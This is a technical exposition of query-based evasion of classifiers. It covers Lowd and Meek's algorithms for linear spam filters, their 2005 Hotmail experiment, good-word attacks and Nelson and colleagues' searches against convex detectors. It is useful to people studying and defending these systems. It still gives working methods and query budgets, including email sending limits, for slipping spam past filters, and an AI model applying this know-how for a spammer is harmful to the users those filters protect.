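An adversary who knows a linear classifier's weights can compute the optimal evasion with one division, but one who sees only its labels has to obtain the same information one bit at a time. Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that this takes few queries if the features are continuous (able to take any real value). If the features are Boolean (either present or absent), learning the weights can take more queries than anyone could make. But if every change counts equally, the adversary can still find an evasion that needs less than twice the minimum number of changes.

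### Measuring the weights of continuous features

In the previous section's example, the classifier has weights (2, 1, 0.5) and threshold 3, and the target is (2, 1, 2). Suppose the first feature costs 5 per unit to change and the other two cost 1 per unit each. The adversary knows these costs, the target and one negative instance, (0, 0, 0), but not the weights or the threshold.

The adversary first looks for a sign witness, which is a pair of inputs that differ in only one feature and get different labels. Such a pair proves that the feature's weight isn't zero and reveals its sign, which is positive if the input labelled malicious has the higher value. To find a witness, the adversary starts from the positive instance and changes one feature at a time to its value in the negative instance. The label has to flip at some point, and the inputs just before and after the flip form the witness.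 This takes at most D queries for D features. In the example it takes one, because setting the first feature to 0 gives (0, 1, 2), which scores 2 and is negative.

Next, the adversary approaches the boundary with a binary search on the first feature between 0 and 2. The search converges on 0.5, where the score is exactly 3. The adversary then moves one more unit, into the negative region, to (−0.5, 1, 2). Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no labels, so the adversary can treat the first feature's weight as 1. On that scale, the new point's score is 1 below the threshold, within the small error of the binary search.

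From this point the adversary can measure every other weight with a line search, changing one feature by larger and larger amounts until the label flips and then narrowing down the exact distance. The second feature has to rise by 2, so its weight is 1/2. The third has to rise by 4, so its weight is 1/4. The adversary now has the weights (1, 0.5, 0.25), which are the true weights divided by 2.

A line search on a feature with zero weight would never end, so the adversary uses the costs to decide when to stop. Lowering the score by 1 with the first feature costs 5, so a feature that costs 1 per unit is a better choice only if its weight is above 1/5 in magnitude. In that case, changing it by 5 in one direction or the other would flip the label. If neither change does, the adversary can ignore the feature without knowing whether its weight is zero or just small.

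The three ratios of weight to cost are 1/5, 1/2 and 1/4, so the second feature is the best one to change. A final line search, starting from the target, lowers that feature from 1 to −2, where the label flips. The cost is 3, the same MAC computed from the known weights in the previous section.

One feature is enough because, under a linear cost, changing the score by one point through feature i always costs cᵢ/|wᵢ|, so the adversary minimizes the total cost by changing only the feature with the lowest ratio.

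Two small errors remain. Because the measured weights are approximate, the adversary may choose a feature slightly worse than the best, and the last search stops slightly past the boundary. Lowd and Meek limit each error to a factor of 1 + ε/4. Since (1 + ε/4)² is less than 1 + ε for any ε below 8, the result is an ε-IMAC. The number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. An adversary who knows how many digits the classifier's parameters have can continue until the weights are exact.

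Nelson and colleagues later found a search that needs fewer queries in the linear case. A more serious limitation is that some queries may not correspond to any real input. In the example, one query sets a feature to −0.5, which no email can have if the feature records whether a word is present.

### Why Boolean weights are hard to learn

Some classifiers on Boolean features are easy to learn completely. One example is a conjunction, a rule that flags a message only if it meets every condition, such as containing a link, mentioning pills and not coming from a known sender. The adversary starts from a positive instance and flips each feature in turn, restoring it afterward. If a flip makes the instance negative, the feature is part of the rule. After D queries, one for each feature, the adversary knows the whole rule and can break whichever condition is easiest. A disjunction, which flags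 a message for any one of several signs, can be learned in the same way from a negative instance. It is harder to evade because the adversary has to remove every sign that the target shows. For some more complicated Boolean rules, evasion itself takes exponentially many queries.

A linear classifier on Boolean features is harder to learn than a conjunction. A feature with a small weight affects the label only if the other features bring the score very close to the threshold. With continuous features the adversary can always move to such a point, but each Boolean feature adds either its full weight or nothing, so there may be no combination that comes close enough. Changing the small-weight feature then never changes the label, so it has no sign witness and is irrelevant to the adversary.

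Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given feature has a sign witness is NP-complete. Their proof starts from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the integers in a list add up to a given total t. They make each integer the weight of one feature, set the threshold to t, and add an extra feature with weight 1/2. A witness for the extra feature is a selection of the other features that the classifier labels negative without the extra feature and positive with it. The selected weights must therefore add up to more than t − 1/2 but at most t, and since they are integers, their sum must be exactly t.

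For example, suppose the integers are 3, 5 and 9. If t is 14, selecting 5 and 9 gives a witness, because the score is 14 without the extra feature and 14.5 with it. If t is 13, no selection sums to 13, so the extra feature never changes the classifier's answer. A method that always detected whether a witness exists would therefore solve subset sum, which is NP-complete, but checking a proposed witness takes only two queries.

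The adversary in this proof knows the weights, so the only difficulty is computation. An adversary who has to learn the weights from labels also faces a limit on queries, which no amount of computing power can remove. Learning theorists have studied this problem under the name Boolean halfspaces. *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries* (Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty, 2014) gives an algorithm for classifiers whose weights are whole numbers from 0 to t. For any fixed t, the number of queries is polynomial in D, with an exponent that grows in proportion to t.

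They also explain why this can't be extended to negative weights, which any spam filter needs for words typical of legitimate mail. Abboud and colleagues had already proved that with weights of −1, 0 and 1, a learner may have to query nearly all of the 2^D inputs. The survey *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) gives the lower bound as 2^D/√D, up to a constant factor. For 100 features, that is around 10²⁹ queries.

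A classifier can be impossible to learn in practice and still be easy to evade. Suppose a filter looks for 100 words and blocks any message that contains more than 50 of them. A second filter follows the same rule but also blocks one particular selection of exactly 50 words. The second filter is still linear, because its designer can give those 50 words slightly more weight and adjust the threshold. There are about 10²⁹ selections of 50 words, and each query can test only one of them, so the adversary cannot feasibly find out which filter is in use. But if the target message contains all 100 words, deleting any 50 gets it past the first filter. This also works against the second filter unless the remaining 50 are the blocked selection, and then the adversary can delete a different 50. Deleting fewer than 50 never works. The adversary can therefore evade either filter with the fewest possible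 deletions, using at most two queries, without needing to learn which filter it faces.

### Evasion at less than twice the minimum

Lowd and Meek's algorithm for Boolean features applies when the cost is uniform, so that an evasion costs as much as the number of features in which it differs from the target. The search starts from the known negative instance, which may differ from the target in hundreds of features. It then tries two kinds of improvement:

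1. undoing a single change;
2. replacing two of the changes with one new change.

If the result is still negative, the adversary keeps it, which lowers the cost by 1. The search stops when neither kind of improvement is possible.

Suppose the score has to fall by at least 5. One change would lower it by 5, and three others by 2 each. The known negative instance uses the three 2s, which lower the score by 6. Undoing any one of them leaves a reduction of 4, which isn't enough, so an adversary who only undid changes would be stuck with three changes when one is enough. Replacing two of the 2s with the 5 gives a reduction of 7 with two changes. The adversary can then undo the remaining 2, leaving only the 5, which is the optimum.

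The search can't stop at more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose the cheapest evasion has m changes and the current one has more than 2m, none of them in common. Let s be the amount by which the score has to fall. The m changes of the cheapest evasion lower the score by at least s in total, so the best of them lowers it by at least s/m. Without any one of its changes, the current evasion lowers the score by less than s, because otherwise the adversary could have undone that change. The remaining changes, of which there are at least 2m, include m separate pairs, and at least one of these pairs lowers the score by less than s/m. Replacing that pair with the best change from the cheapest evasion lowers the score further, so the result is still negative and the search would have found this improvement. If the two evasions have some changes in common, the same argument applies to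 the others.

In a poster on the same work, Lowd and Meek state the bound as strictly less than twice the optimum. The search can miss the optimum. If the score has to fall by 10, two changes worth 5 each are enough, but an adversary who starts with three changes worth 4 each can't improve on them. Undoing one change lowers the score by only 8, and replacing two with one worth 5 lowers it by only 9. The adversary therefore makes three changes instead of two, or 1.5 times the minimum.

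The argument requires every change to have the same cost. If costs differ, replacing two changes with one can raise the total cost, so the number of changes no longer measures the cost of evasion.

This search doesn't require the adversary to estimate any weights. The hard cases in the previous subsection don't matter here either, because a feature without a sign witness can't contribute to any evasion. However, the simple version of the algorithm uses many queries. With 100 changes there are 4,950 pairs, and with 23,000 possible replacements a full round of tests takes over 100 million queries. Lowd and Meek reduce this by dividing the changes into 50 separate pairs and testing only those, which is enough because at least one pair in any such division is average or worse. They also avoid retrying replacements that have failed.

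### The spam experiment of 2005

Lowd and Meek tested the improved algorithm on two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, each labelled as spam or legitimate by the volunteer who received it. The filters used almost 290,000 Boolean features. One was a naive Bayes filter, which calculates each word's weight independently, based on how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which is a logistic regression and adjusts all the weights together to separate the two kinds of mail.

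The simulated spammer didn't know the full list of features and worked from one of three word lists: 23,000 words from an English dictionary, the 1,000 most common English words in the training data, or 1,000 random English words that the filter used. Each word added or disguised had a cost of 1. For each filter and word list, Lowd and Meek ran the search 1,000 times, each time starting from one spam message and one legitimate message. They compared the results with the MAC, which they computed from the filter's actual weights.

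| Filter and word list | Median cost | Median ratio to MAC | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
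| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The worst ratio was 1.5 in all six cases, well within the guarantee. The median ratios mean that in at least half the runs, the number of words the spammer changed was within 17% of the minimum. Even a near-optimal evasion can require many changes, though, up to 761 words for the naive Bayes filter.

These figures exclude the runs in which the search never found a sign witness, 16.3% of them for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. In those runs, features outside the body of the message influenced its label so strongly that exchanging all the words in the body didn't flip it. Lowd and Meek argue that a spammer could also alter the subject line or, at worst, start again with a different pair of messages. A failed search probably wastes few queries, since it needs no more than there are words to exchange. But the theory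 doesn't account for these failures, because it assumes the adversary can change every feature.

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, letting through 31% less spam according to Lowd and Meek's companion paper on the same data, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. Yet evading it took less than half as many changes, because it had more features with very large weights. Lowd and Meek also set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, partly because the volunteers' labels were unreliable. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to evade, so a filter that blocked little enough legitimate mail for users to tolerate might have been easier to evade than the table suggests.

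### What a query costs when it is an email

A search with a polynomial number of queries can still be impractical for a spammer, who has to send each one as an email. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million spam messages past a filter, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. At the first example's ratio of one test per 100 successful messages, the median search against the naive Bayes filter with the dictionary would be reasonable only for a campaign of about 26 million messages or more.

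Current limits on email accounts suggest how long these searches would take. Google allows an account on Workspace, its email service for organisations, to receive at most 60 messages a minute, or 86,400 a day. At that rate, one test account could receive the 261,000 messages of the median dictionary search in about three days, and the 9,000 of the search that needed the fewest in two and a half hours. Sending is slower, because a paid Workspace account can send only 2,000 messages a day, according to Google, which also warns that it may permanently block accounts that send spam from sending email. At 2,000 messages a day, the two searches would take 131 days and 4.5 days, and the longest run in the experiment would take nearly nine years.

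A spammer with a private mail server isn't bound by the sending limit, but may get less reliable answers. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages in a day to personal Gmail accounts permanently becomes a "bulk sender" and must meet stricter requirements, such as authenticating all mail. Messages that don't comply may go to the spam folder or be rejected, and Google has enforced this more strictly since November 2025. A message may therefore fail because of who sent it rather than what it says, and the same text could pass as the first query but fail as the five-thousandth. Lowd and Meek's algorithm assumes a fixed classifier, and a single wrong answer can make it permanently discard a useful change.

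A spammer may not need so many queries, however, because most of them seem to go to checking that no further replacement works. Against the naive Bayes filter, the median evasion had 23 changes, or about 11 pairs. Testing 11 pairs against 23,000 words takes 253,000 queries, close to the actual median of 261,000. For maximum entropy, the same calculation gives 115,000, close to the actual median of 119,000. If this explanation is right, an adversary who gave up the guarantee could stop much earlier.

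The results in *Good Word Attacks* also indicate that the first few thousand queries help the spammer most. In these experiments the spammer looks for a list of words typical of legitimate mail, which can disguise any number of messages. Once the spammer has a sign witness, testing whether a word helps takes one query, since the spammer only has to add it to the message that the filter barely blocks. The table shows how many words it takes to get half of all blocked spam past each filter, with the number of queries in brackets.

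| How the spammer chooses the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public text collections, without queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| The first helpful words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The most helpful words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Against naive Bayes, a spammer can roughly halve the number of words added to a message with about 3,000 queries, and halve it again with another 59,000. A spammer willing to add 150 words needs no queries.

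A word list also loses its value if the filter changes. When spammers used the lists of first helpful words, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam and the maximum entropy filter almost 100% less. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on data that included disguised messages, both blocked about as much of the disguised spam as they had of the original. For this to work in practice, the provider has to retrain the filter faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" is possible.

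## Convex classifiers: evading without reconstructing the boundary

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features measures the weights of a linear classifier and then picks the best feature to change, but a detector with a curved boundary may have no short list of weights to measure. Nelson and colleagues showed that an adversary can still find an ε-IMAC efficiently under ℓ1 costs, without learning most of the boundary, if either the positive set or the negative set is convex. If the positive set is convex, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to D, the number of features. If the negative set is convex, their method takes about D⁵ queries, and a later algorithm takes about D².

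### Which detectors are convex-inducing

A linear classifier's positive and negative sets are both half-spaces, so both are convex. In most other convex-inducing classifiers, only one of the two sets is convex.

| Detector | Which inputs it labels malicious | Convex set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | those that score above a threshold | both |
| Hypersphere anomaly detector | those too far from a central point | negative |
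| Bounded PCA | those too far from the few directions in which normal data mostly vary | negative |
| Density threshold | those that are too improbable under a model of normal data | negative, if the density is log-concave |
| Several linear tests | those that fail any one of the tests | negative |
| Several linear tests | those that fail all of the tests | positive |

PCA (principal component analysis) is a standard way to find the main directions of variation in data, and researchers have used it to look for unusual network traffic. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, as it is for the normal distribution. The region where such a density exceeds a threshold is always convex. Nelson and colleagues also mention "uni-modal" densities, which have a single peak, but in two or more dimensions the region where one of these exceeds a threshold can be star-shaped without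 being convex.

The three anomaly detectors in the table all have a convex negative set, because they model normal behaviour and flag everything else. A convex positive set is more natural for a detector that models the attack. The adversary needs a different algorithm for each case, and the one for convex negative sets takes many more queries.

If the negative set is convex, the adversary has to minimise a convex cost over a convex set. That is a standard optimisation problem, except that the adversary can explore the set only through membership queries. If the positive set is convex, the adversary is inside it and has to find the shortest way out. This is hard for most cost functions, and for straight-line distance it can take exponentially many queries. It is easy for ℓ1 costs because of the shape of their cost balls. (The cost ball of size C contains every input that costs at most C.)

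With two features and a cost of 1 per unit of change, the ℓ1 ball of cost C is a diamond centred on the target. Each of its four corners is an input that raises or lowers one feature by C and leaves the other unchanged. With D features, the ball has 2D corners. If the positive set is convex and contains all the corners, it contains the whole ball, so 2D queries are enough to prove that no evading input has cost C or less.

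The same test fails for a convex negative set. Suppose the target is (0, 0) and the negative set is a disc of radius 0.3 around (0.6, 0.6). All four corners of the diamond of size 1 are positive, yet the point (0.39, 0.39) is negative and has a cost of 0.78. The disc doesn't touch either axis, so an adversary who changes only one feature will never find a negative instance, however large the change.

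### The shortest way out of a convex positive set

The proof uses the fact that any input in the cost ball is a weighted average of the corners and the target. Suppose an input x differs from the target by δ_d in feature d, and its cost A(x) = Σ c_d·|δ_d| is at most C. For each feature that changes, the corner in the direction of the change differs from the target by C/c_d in that feature alone, and it gets weight c_d·|δ_d|/C. The target gets the remaining weight, 1 − A(x)/C. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the average is x. For example, if C is 10 and each unit costs 1, an input that raises the first feature by 3 and lowers the second by 5 is 0.3 of one corner, 0.5 of another and 0.2 of the target. A convex set contains every weighted average of its points, so if the corners are positive, x is positive too.

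So if any evasion has cost C, at least one evasion that changes a single feature also has cost C. As in the linear case, the adversary can therefore ignore combinations of changes and only has to find which of the 2D directions leaves the positive set at the lowest cost.

Nelson and colleagues' basic algorithm, multi-line search, runs the binary search from the first section along all 2D directions together. At each step, the adversary queries the corners at the cost being tested one by one, and stops querying at the first negative label because one negative instance proves a new upper bound.

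After a negative label, the adversary can also drop every direction that just tested positive at the same cost. By convexity, every point between the target and a positive corner is positive, so those directions can't contain a lower-cost evasion than the one just found.

Suppose there are two features, each unit of change costs 1, and the initial bounds are 1 and 100. The boundary is 60 away if the adversary lowers the first feature, 80 away if it lowers the second, 45 away if it raises the second and 37 away if it raises the first. If the adversary tries the directions in that order, the search runs like this:

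| Cost tested | Labels | Directions left | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | four positive | 4 | 10 to 100 |
| 31.6 | four positive | 4 | 31.6 to 100 |
| 56.2 | two positive, then one negative | 2 | 31.6 to 56.2 |
| 42.2 | one positive, then one negative | 1 | 31.6 to 42.2 |
| 36.5 | one positive | 1 | 36.5 to 42.2 |
| 39.2 | one negative | 1 | 36.5 to 39.2 |

The adversary uses 15 queries. Without stopping early or dropping directions, it would have used 24. In general, multi-line search needs at most 2D·L_ε queries, where L_ε is the number of steps in the binary search.

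### Starting without good bounds

The search requires a lower bound above zero, which a real adversary may not have. Nelson and colleagues find one with a procedure they call spiral search. The costs it tries are the upper bound divided by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. An upper bound of 100 gives costs of 50, 25, 6.25 and 0.39. The adversary queries one direction after another at the current cost. After a negative label, it moves to the next lower cost and drops the directions that were positive at the old one. The procedure ends when all the remaining directions are positive at the current cost.

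Each direction gets a positive label at most once, so the total is at most 2D queries plus one for each reduction. If D is 100 and the MAC is 1, the total is at most 203 queries. If the target lies exactly on the boundary, the procedure never ends, but in that case no ε-IMAC exists.

An adversary who has a lower bound but no negative instance can test all the corners at costs that rise by the same factors until one is negative. This isn't guaranteed to work when the negative set is convex, since the axes may miss it, as they miss the disc in the earlier example.

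If a feature is immutable, its weight is infinite and the adversary leaves out its two directions. If a feature has zero weight, the cost ball stretches to infinity along that feature and has no corners there. A zero-cost evasion may therefore lie arbitrarily far away, and no finite set of queries can rule it out. Nelson and colleagues suggest giving such features a small weight and repeating the search as the weight shrinks towards zero, but this comes with no guarantee.

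### When the K-step variant saves queries

Multi-line search wastes queries if the boundary is about equally far away in every direction, because the adversary then queries nearly all the corners at every step and can't drop any direction until late. The adversary could instead finish a line search in one direction before starting the next, but that wastes queries if the first direction is a poor one. K-step multi-line search combines the two approaches.

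In each round, the adversary picks one direction and runs K steps of binary search along it. This gives a candidate lower bound, the highest cost at which that direction is known to be positive. The adversary then tests the other directions at that cost. If they are all positive, the candidate is a true lower bound, and the round has made K steps of progress. If one is negative, the adversary has found a lower-cost evasion and drops every direction that was positive, including the one it just searched.

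Rounds in which the candidate holds up are expensive, at K + 2D − 1 queries each, but there can be only about L_ε/K of them. A round in which it fails costs K queries plus one for each direction dropped. Since it drops at least one, there can be at most 2D − 1 of these rounds. A large K makes the first kind of round rarer and the second kind more expensive. The best compromise is K = ⌈√L_ε⌉, which limits the total to

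L_ε + (2⌈√L_ε⌉ + 1)·2D

queries. For a detector with 100 features and initial bounds of 1 and 100, the two guarantees compare as follows:

| ε | L_ε | Multi-line search | K-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 1,200 | 1,406 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 1,800 | 1,409 |
| 0.000001 | 23 | 4,600 | 2,223 |

At ε = 0.1, the refinement doesn't improve the guarantee. Much of the apparent loss comes from rounding in the formula, and a less simplified version of the bound gives 1,206. With these starting bounds, the K-step guarantee is better once ε is below about 0.037. Few spammers would care about a difference that small, so the K-step variant matters more to the theory than to an attacker.

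Both searches work on linear classifiers, where the K-step search's query bound also grows more slowly than that of Lowd and Meek's method, which is proportional to D·L_ε. The 2010 manuscript by Nelson and colleagues also proposes a shortcut for linear classifiers, which is to search each feature only in the direction that leads towards the known negative instance. This can miss the best direction, which a search of all 2D directions would include. Suppose the weights are (2, 1), the threshold is −3 and the target is (0, 0). The minimum-cost evasion lowers the first feature by 1.5. If the known negative instance is (1, −10), the shortcut tries only raising the first feature and lowering the second, so the best it can find has a cost of 3, twice the minimum.

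### How few queries could be enough

Nelson and colleagues prove that, for any convex cost function, every algorithm for convex positive sets needs at least max{D, L_ε} queries in the worst case. With D = 100 features, the bound is 100 queries at all three levels of precision in the table.

The proof that D queries are necessary constructs two classifiers that label the adversary's queries identically but require different evasions. Suppose the adversary has made fewer than D queries, and every query with cost below the initial upper bound C₀⁻ was labeled positive. The positive set could contain all inputs with cost below C₀⁻, in which case the MAC is C₀⁻. But fewer than D points always lie on some flat surface through the target, just as any two points in three-dimensional space lie on a plane through a third. The positive set could therefore be a thin shape around that surface, only as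 thick as the small ball that the initial lower bound C₀⁺ guarantees. The lowest-cost evasion would then leave the surface sideways, and the MAC would be C₀⁺. An ε-IMAC costs at least C₀⁻ for the thick set and at most (1+ε)·C₀⁺ for the thin one. Unless the initial bounds were already within a factor of 1+ε of each other, no single input is near-optimal for both classifiers.

The other part of the bound holds because, in the worst case, a query at cost C narrows the gap no faster than a step of binary search. In that case, the label is positive if C is at most the geometric mean of the lower and upper bounds and negative otherwise, so one query can reduce the ratio between them to its square root at best.

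An adversary who tries the directions in random order can, on average, close most of the gap between this minimum of 100 queries and the guarantee of 1,200, as long as the classifier stays fixed. After a full line search in the first direction, it queries each new direction once, at the cost of the best evasion so far divided by 1+ε. If the label is positive, the direction can't improve on the best evasion by that factor. The adversary needs another line search only if the label is negative. In a random order, the expected number of directions that beat all earlier ones, counting the first, is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/200, or about 5.9. The expected total is therefore at most 200 + 5.9·L_ε queries, which is about 235 for ε = 0.1 and 335 for ε = 0.000001.

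### Searching inside a convex negative set

When the negative set is convex, the adversary can't test a cost by checking the corners of the cost ball, because the negative set may enter the ball anywhere. Nelson and colleagues instead use a randomised ellipsoid method that Bertsimas and Vempala published in 2004 for optimising over a convex set with membership queries. They run it inside another binary search, where it determines, for each cost C, whether the negative set contains an input that costs at most C.

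The adversary starts with a bounded region around its known negative instance, large enough to contain every negative input that could be cheaper. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw random points from the region.
2. If one of them costs at most C, stop, because C is an upper bound on the MAC.
3. Otherwise, average half of the points to estimate the region's centre.
4. Cut the region in two through that centre and discard the part that can't contain anything cheaper.

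The adversary can make this cut because it knows its own cost function. For example, if the target is (0, 0), the cost is |x₁| + |x₂| and the centre is (3, 2), then every input with a lower cost than the centre satisfies x₁ + x₂ < 5. The adversary can discard everything on the other side of that line without a query. In general, the slope of the cost function at the centre determines the cut, so the method works for any convex cost, including weighted ℓp costs with p ≥ 1. Each cut removes at least a third of the volume with high probability, if there are enough random points and the region is not too elongated.

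Drawing the random points takes almost all the queries. Because the adversary doesn't know the region's shape, it has to explore it with a random walk called hit-and-run. From a negative point, it chooses a random direction and finds a point in that direction outside the region. It then picks a random point on the segment between the two. If that point is also outside, the adversary shortens the segment and tries again. Otherwise, it moves there. After about D³ moves, its position is practically random within the region.

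The walk is slow in a long, thin region because most directions soon lead out of it. The adversary therefore first uses about D⁴ queries to find a transformation that makes the region rounder. Later, it chooses directions by combining points it has already sampled, so the directions tend to follow the region's longer dimensions.

Each round needs about D random points, each point needs about D³ moves, and the number of rounds is proportional to D, so the total is about D⁵ queries. The binary search doesn't add another factor of this size, since the adversary can reuse the shrunken region when it moves to a lower cost.

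For 100 features, D⁵ is 10 billion. At the limit of 2,000 emails a day from the previous section, the search would take more than 13,000 years. Even against a detector that runs on the adversary's own computer and labels 1,000 inputs per second, it would take about four months. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which can be large. For example, if the initial region is 100 times as wide as the smallest ball that the search must not miss, the ratio of their volumes is 100¹⁰⁰. If each cut removes a third of the volume, the search needs 1,136 rounds rather than 100 to cover that ratio.

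The guarantee is also probabilistic. If the method stops without finding an evasion that costs at most C, there is still a small chance that one exists. In that case, the adversary would set too high a lower bound and might accept an evasion that isn't near-optimal.

### Later improvements

*Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (2017) reduced the number of membership queries needed to minimise a convex function over a convex set to about D², ignoring logarithmic factors. Its algorithm uses about D queries to construct a hyperplane that separates a given outside point from the set, and well-known optimisation methods can find the minimum with about D such hyperplanes. The algorithm also has to evaluate the function being minimised, but an adversary who knows its own cost function can do this without queries. With 100 features, D² is 10,000, a million times less than D⁵, so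 this kind of search may be feasible against a detector that a spammer can reach only by email.

It may not be possible to reduce the number of queries much further. *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) concerns how many membership queries are needed to minimise a linear function over a convex set. Evasion under ℓ1 costs includes such problems. For example, if every negative instance has higher feature values than the target, the absolute values in the cost function make no difference and the cost is linear. The lower bound should therefore apply to evasion too, at least when ε is small. Evasion would then take roughly D times as many queries for a general convex negative set as for a convex positive set. This would help anomaly detectors but wouldn't make evasion infeasible.

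Some anomaly detectors may be much easier to evade than convex classifiers in general. For example, a sphere in D dimensions is determined by D + 1 points on its surface, if they are in general position. An adversary who knows that the detector uses a hypersphere can find these points with D + 1 line searches that start from the known negative instance. With 100 features and 20 queries per line search, this takes about 2,000 queries. The adversary then knows the classifier and can compute the best evasion without further queries.

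An adversary that knows the classifier is convex-inducing, but not which of its sets is convex, can run both searches and keep the result with the lower adversarial cost. The guarantee still holds for the search that matches the convex set, and the total number of queries is still polynomial.

Together, the corner search and the ellipsoid method handle both convex positive and convex negative sets for ℓ1 costs, but for other values of p only one of the two cases is covered. If p is below 1, the corner search still works for convex positive sets, because the cost ball lies inside the ℓ1 ball with the same corners, but the ellipsoid method doesn't apply because the cost is no longer convex. If p is above 1, the ellipsoid method works for convex negative sets, but for convex positive sets and small enough ε, the number of queries is exponential.

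### Why the adversary doesn't need the boundary

At any point in a search, the version space is the set of classifiers in the family that agree with all the labels seen so far. Reverse engineering has to shrink this set until the remaining classifiers agree on nearly every input. An adversary who only wants to evade detection can stop as soon as one input is an ε-IMAC for every classifier in the set, even if they disagree almost everywhere else.

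In the two-feature example, the adversary knows after 15 queries that raising the first feature by 39.2 is within 7.5% of the optimum. It still doesn't know whether the input that lowers both features by 40 is positive or negative, because some convex positive sets that fit all the labels contain that input and others don't. But reaching that input takes a total change of 80, so its label can't affect the choice. With 100 features, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to raise or lower every feature, and the search leaves nearly all of them unexplored.

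Learning the whole boundary can take far more queries. Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, prove this with a family of shapes based on the ℓ1 ball, which has 2^D flat faces in D dimensions. The shape stays convex when very shallow pyramids are added to any subset of these faces, which gives 2^(2^D) possible shapes. A membership query can show at most whether one particular pyramid is present. To identify the exact shape, a learner may therefore have to test every face, which takes about 10³⁰ queries for 100 features.

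Suppose one of these shapes is the positive set and the target is at its centre. The pyramids never extend past the ball's corners, so the corners are on the boundary whichever faces have pyramids. For an adversary with the matching ℓ1 cost, going slightly past any corner is near-optimal against every shape in the family. An adversary that knew the family could therefore evade the detector without any queries, even though it could never find out which shape the detector used.

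Reverse engineering doesn't usually require exact identification, and these shapes are easy to approximate. All the pyramids together add only 1/(D − 1) to the ball's volume, so the plain ball is a good approximation. To rule out approximate learning too, Goyal and Rademacher combine many of these shapes into higher-dimensional ones. If two small shapes overlap in 99% of their volume, combining 500 independent pairs like this gives two large shapes that overlap in only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, of theirs. Goyal and Rademacher use error-correcting codes to select shapes that differ in enough pyramids to make any two combinations almost disjoint. A learner who can approximate one of these combinations has therefore identified it exactly.

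The resulting theorem applies to learners that may use randomness and can request random points from the set as well as make membership queries. To approximate the set within a relative error τ with probability above one half, they need at least 2^Ω(√(D/τ)) queries, for τ between 8/D and 1/8. Ω leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified, so the theorem gives no definite number of queries for a detector with 100 features. But the number needed to learn the set grows faster than any polynomial in D, whereas evasion under ℓ1 costs takes only a polynomial number.

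Goyal and Rademacher also mention a simpler argument for deterministic learners. Anyone who has learned a convex set can calculate its volume, and earlier work had shown that estimating the volume deterministically takes exponentially many membership queries.

These results concern the family of all convex sets, but many detectors belong to smaller families that are easier to learn. *Learning Convex Concepts from Gaussian Distributions with PCA* points out that the exponential lower bounds don't apply to intersections of polynomially many half-spaces, such as the negative set of a filter that blocks any message failing one of 50 linear tests. *Efficient learning of simplices* (2012) gives a method for learning a bounded intersection of D + 1 half-spaces from a polynomial number of random points inside it. Reverse engineering may therefore be practical against a detector made of a few simple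 rules, and the adversary can reuse the result for any number of targets.

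## When near-optimal evasion provably needs too many queries

Convex classifiers are easy to evade under ℓ1 costs, but for some other pairings of classifier family and cost function, every algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Lowd and Meek give an example with Boolean features, in which the classifier labels only two inputs negative, x′ and x″. The adversary starts with x″, but x′ has a lower cost. Querying any other input returns a positive label, which eliminates only that input. The adversary has to try inputs one at a time until it finds x′, and with 100 features there are about 10³⁰ of them.

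Lowd and Meek's definition allows more queries for classifiers with longer descriptions, but this classifier's description is short because it only has to specify two inputs. Accepting a somewhat worse evasion doesn't help the adversary either, because no evading input lies between x′ and x″. The adversary has a chance of finding x′ if it is very close to the target, because it can try the lowest-cost inputs first. If every change costs 1, only 166,750 inputs are within three changes of the target, compared with about 2×10¹³ within ten.

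### A hidden hole in a useful filter

A useful spam filter can present the same difficulty as one that accepts only two messages. The earlier filter blocks any message containing more than 50 of 100 listed words, so a spammer whose target contains all 100 can evade it by deleting any 50. Suppose the provider adds an exception for one exact message, such as an automated notice, that contains 80 of the words. The exception lowers the MAC from 50 to 20, but only one of the about 5×10²⁰ ways to delete 20 words produces the exempt message. A spammer who has never seen the notice will in practice settle for deleting 50 words, 2.5 times the minimum.

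The provider has made near-optimal evasion infeasible by making the filter weaker. The 50 deletions that were optimal before the exception are now far from optimal, although the spammer is no worse off and might even find the exception by luck. Near-optimality is measured against the best evasion that exists, so an evasion that needs few deletions but that nobody can find makes a filter look harder to evade.

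This filter combines two linear classifiers and blocks a message only if both flag it. One counts the listed words. The other counts the features on which a message matches the exempt one, and flags the message unless they all match. Against a single linear classifier, Lowd and Meek's search for Boolean features guarantees evasion with less than twice the minimum number of changes, but that guarantee fails even for these two combined. Stevens and Lowd (2013) study such combinations in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*.

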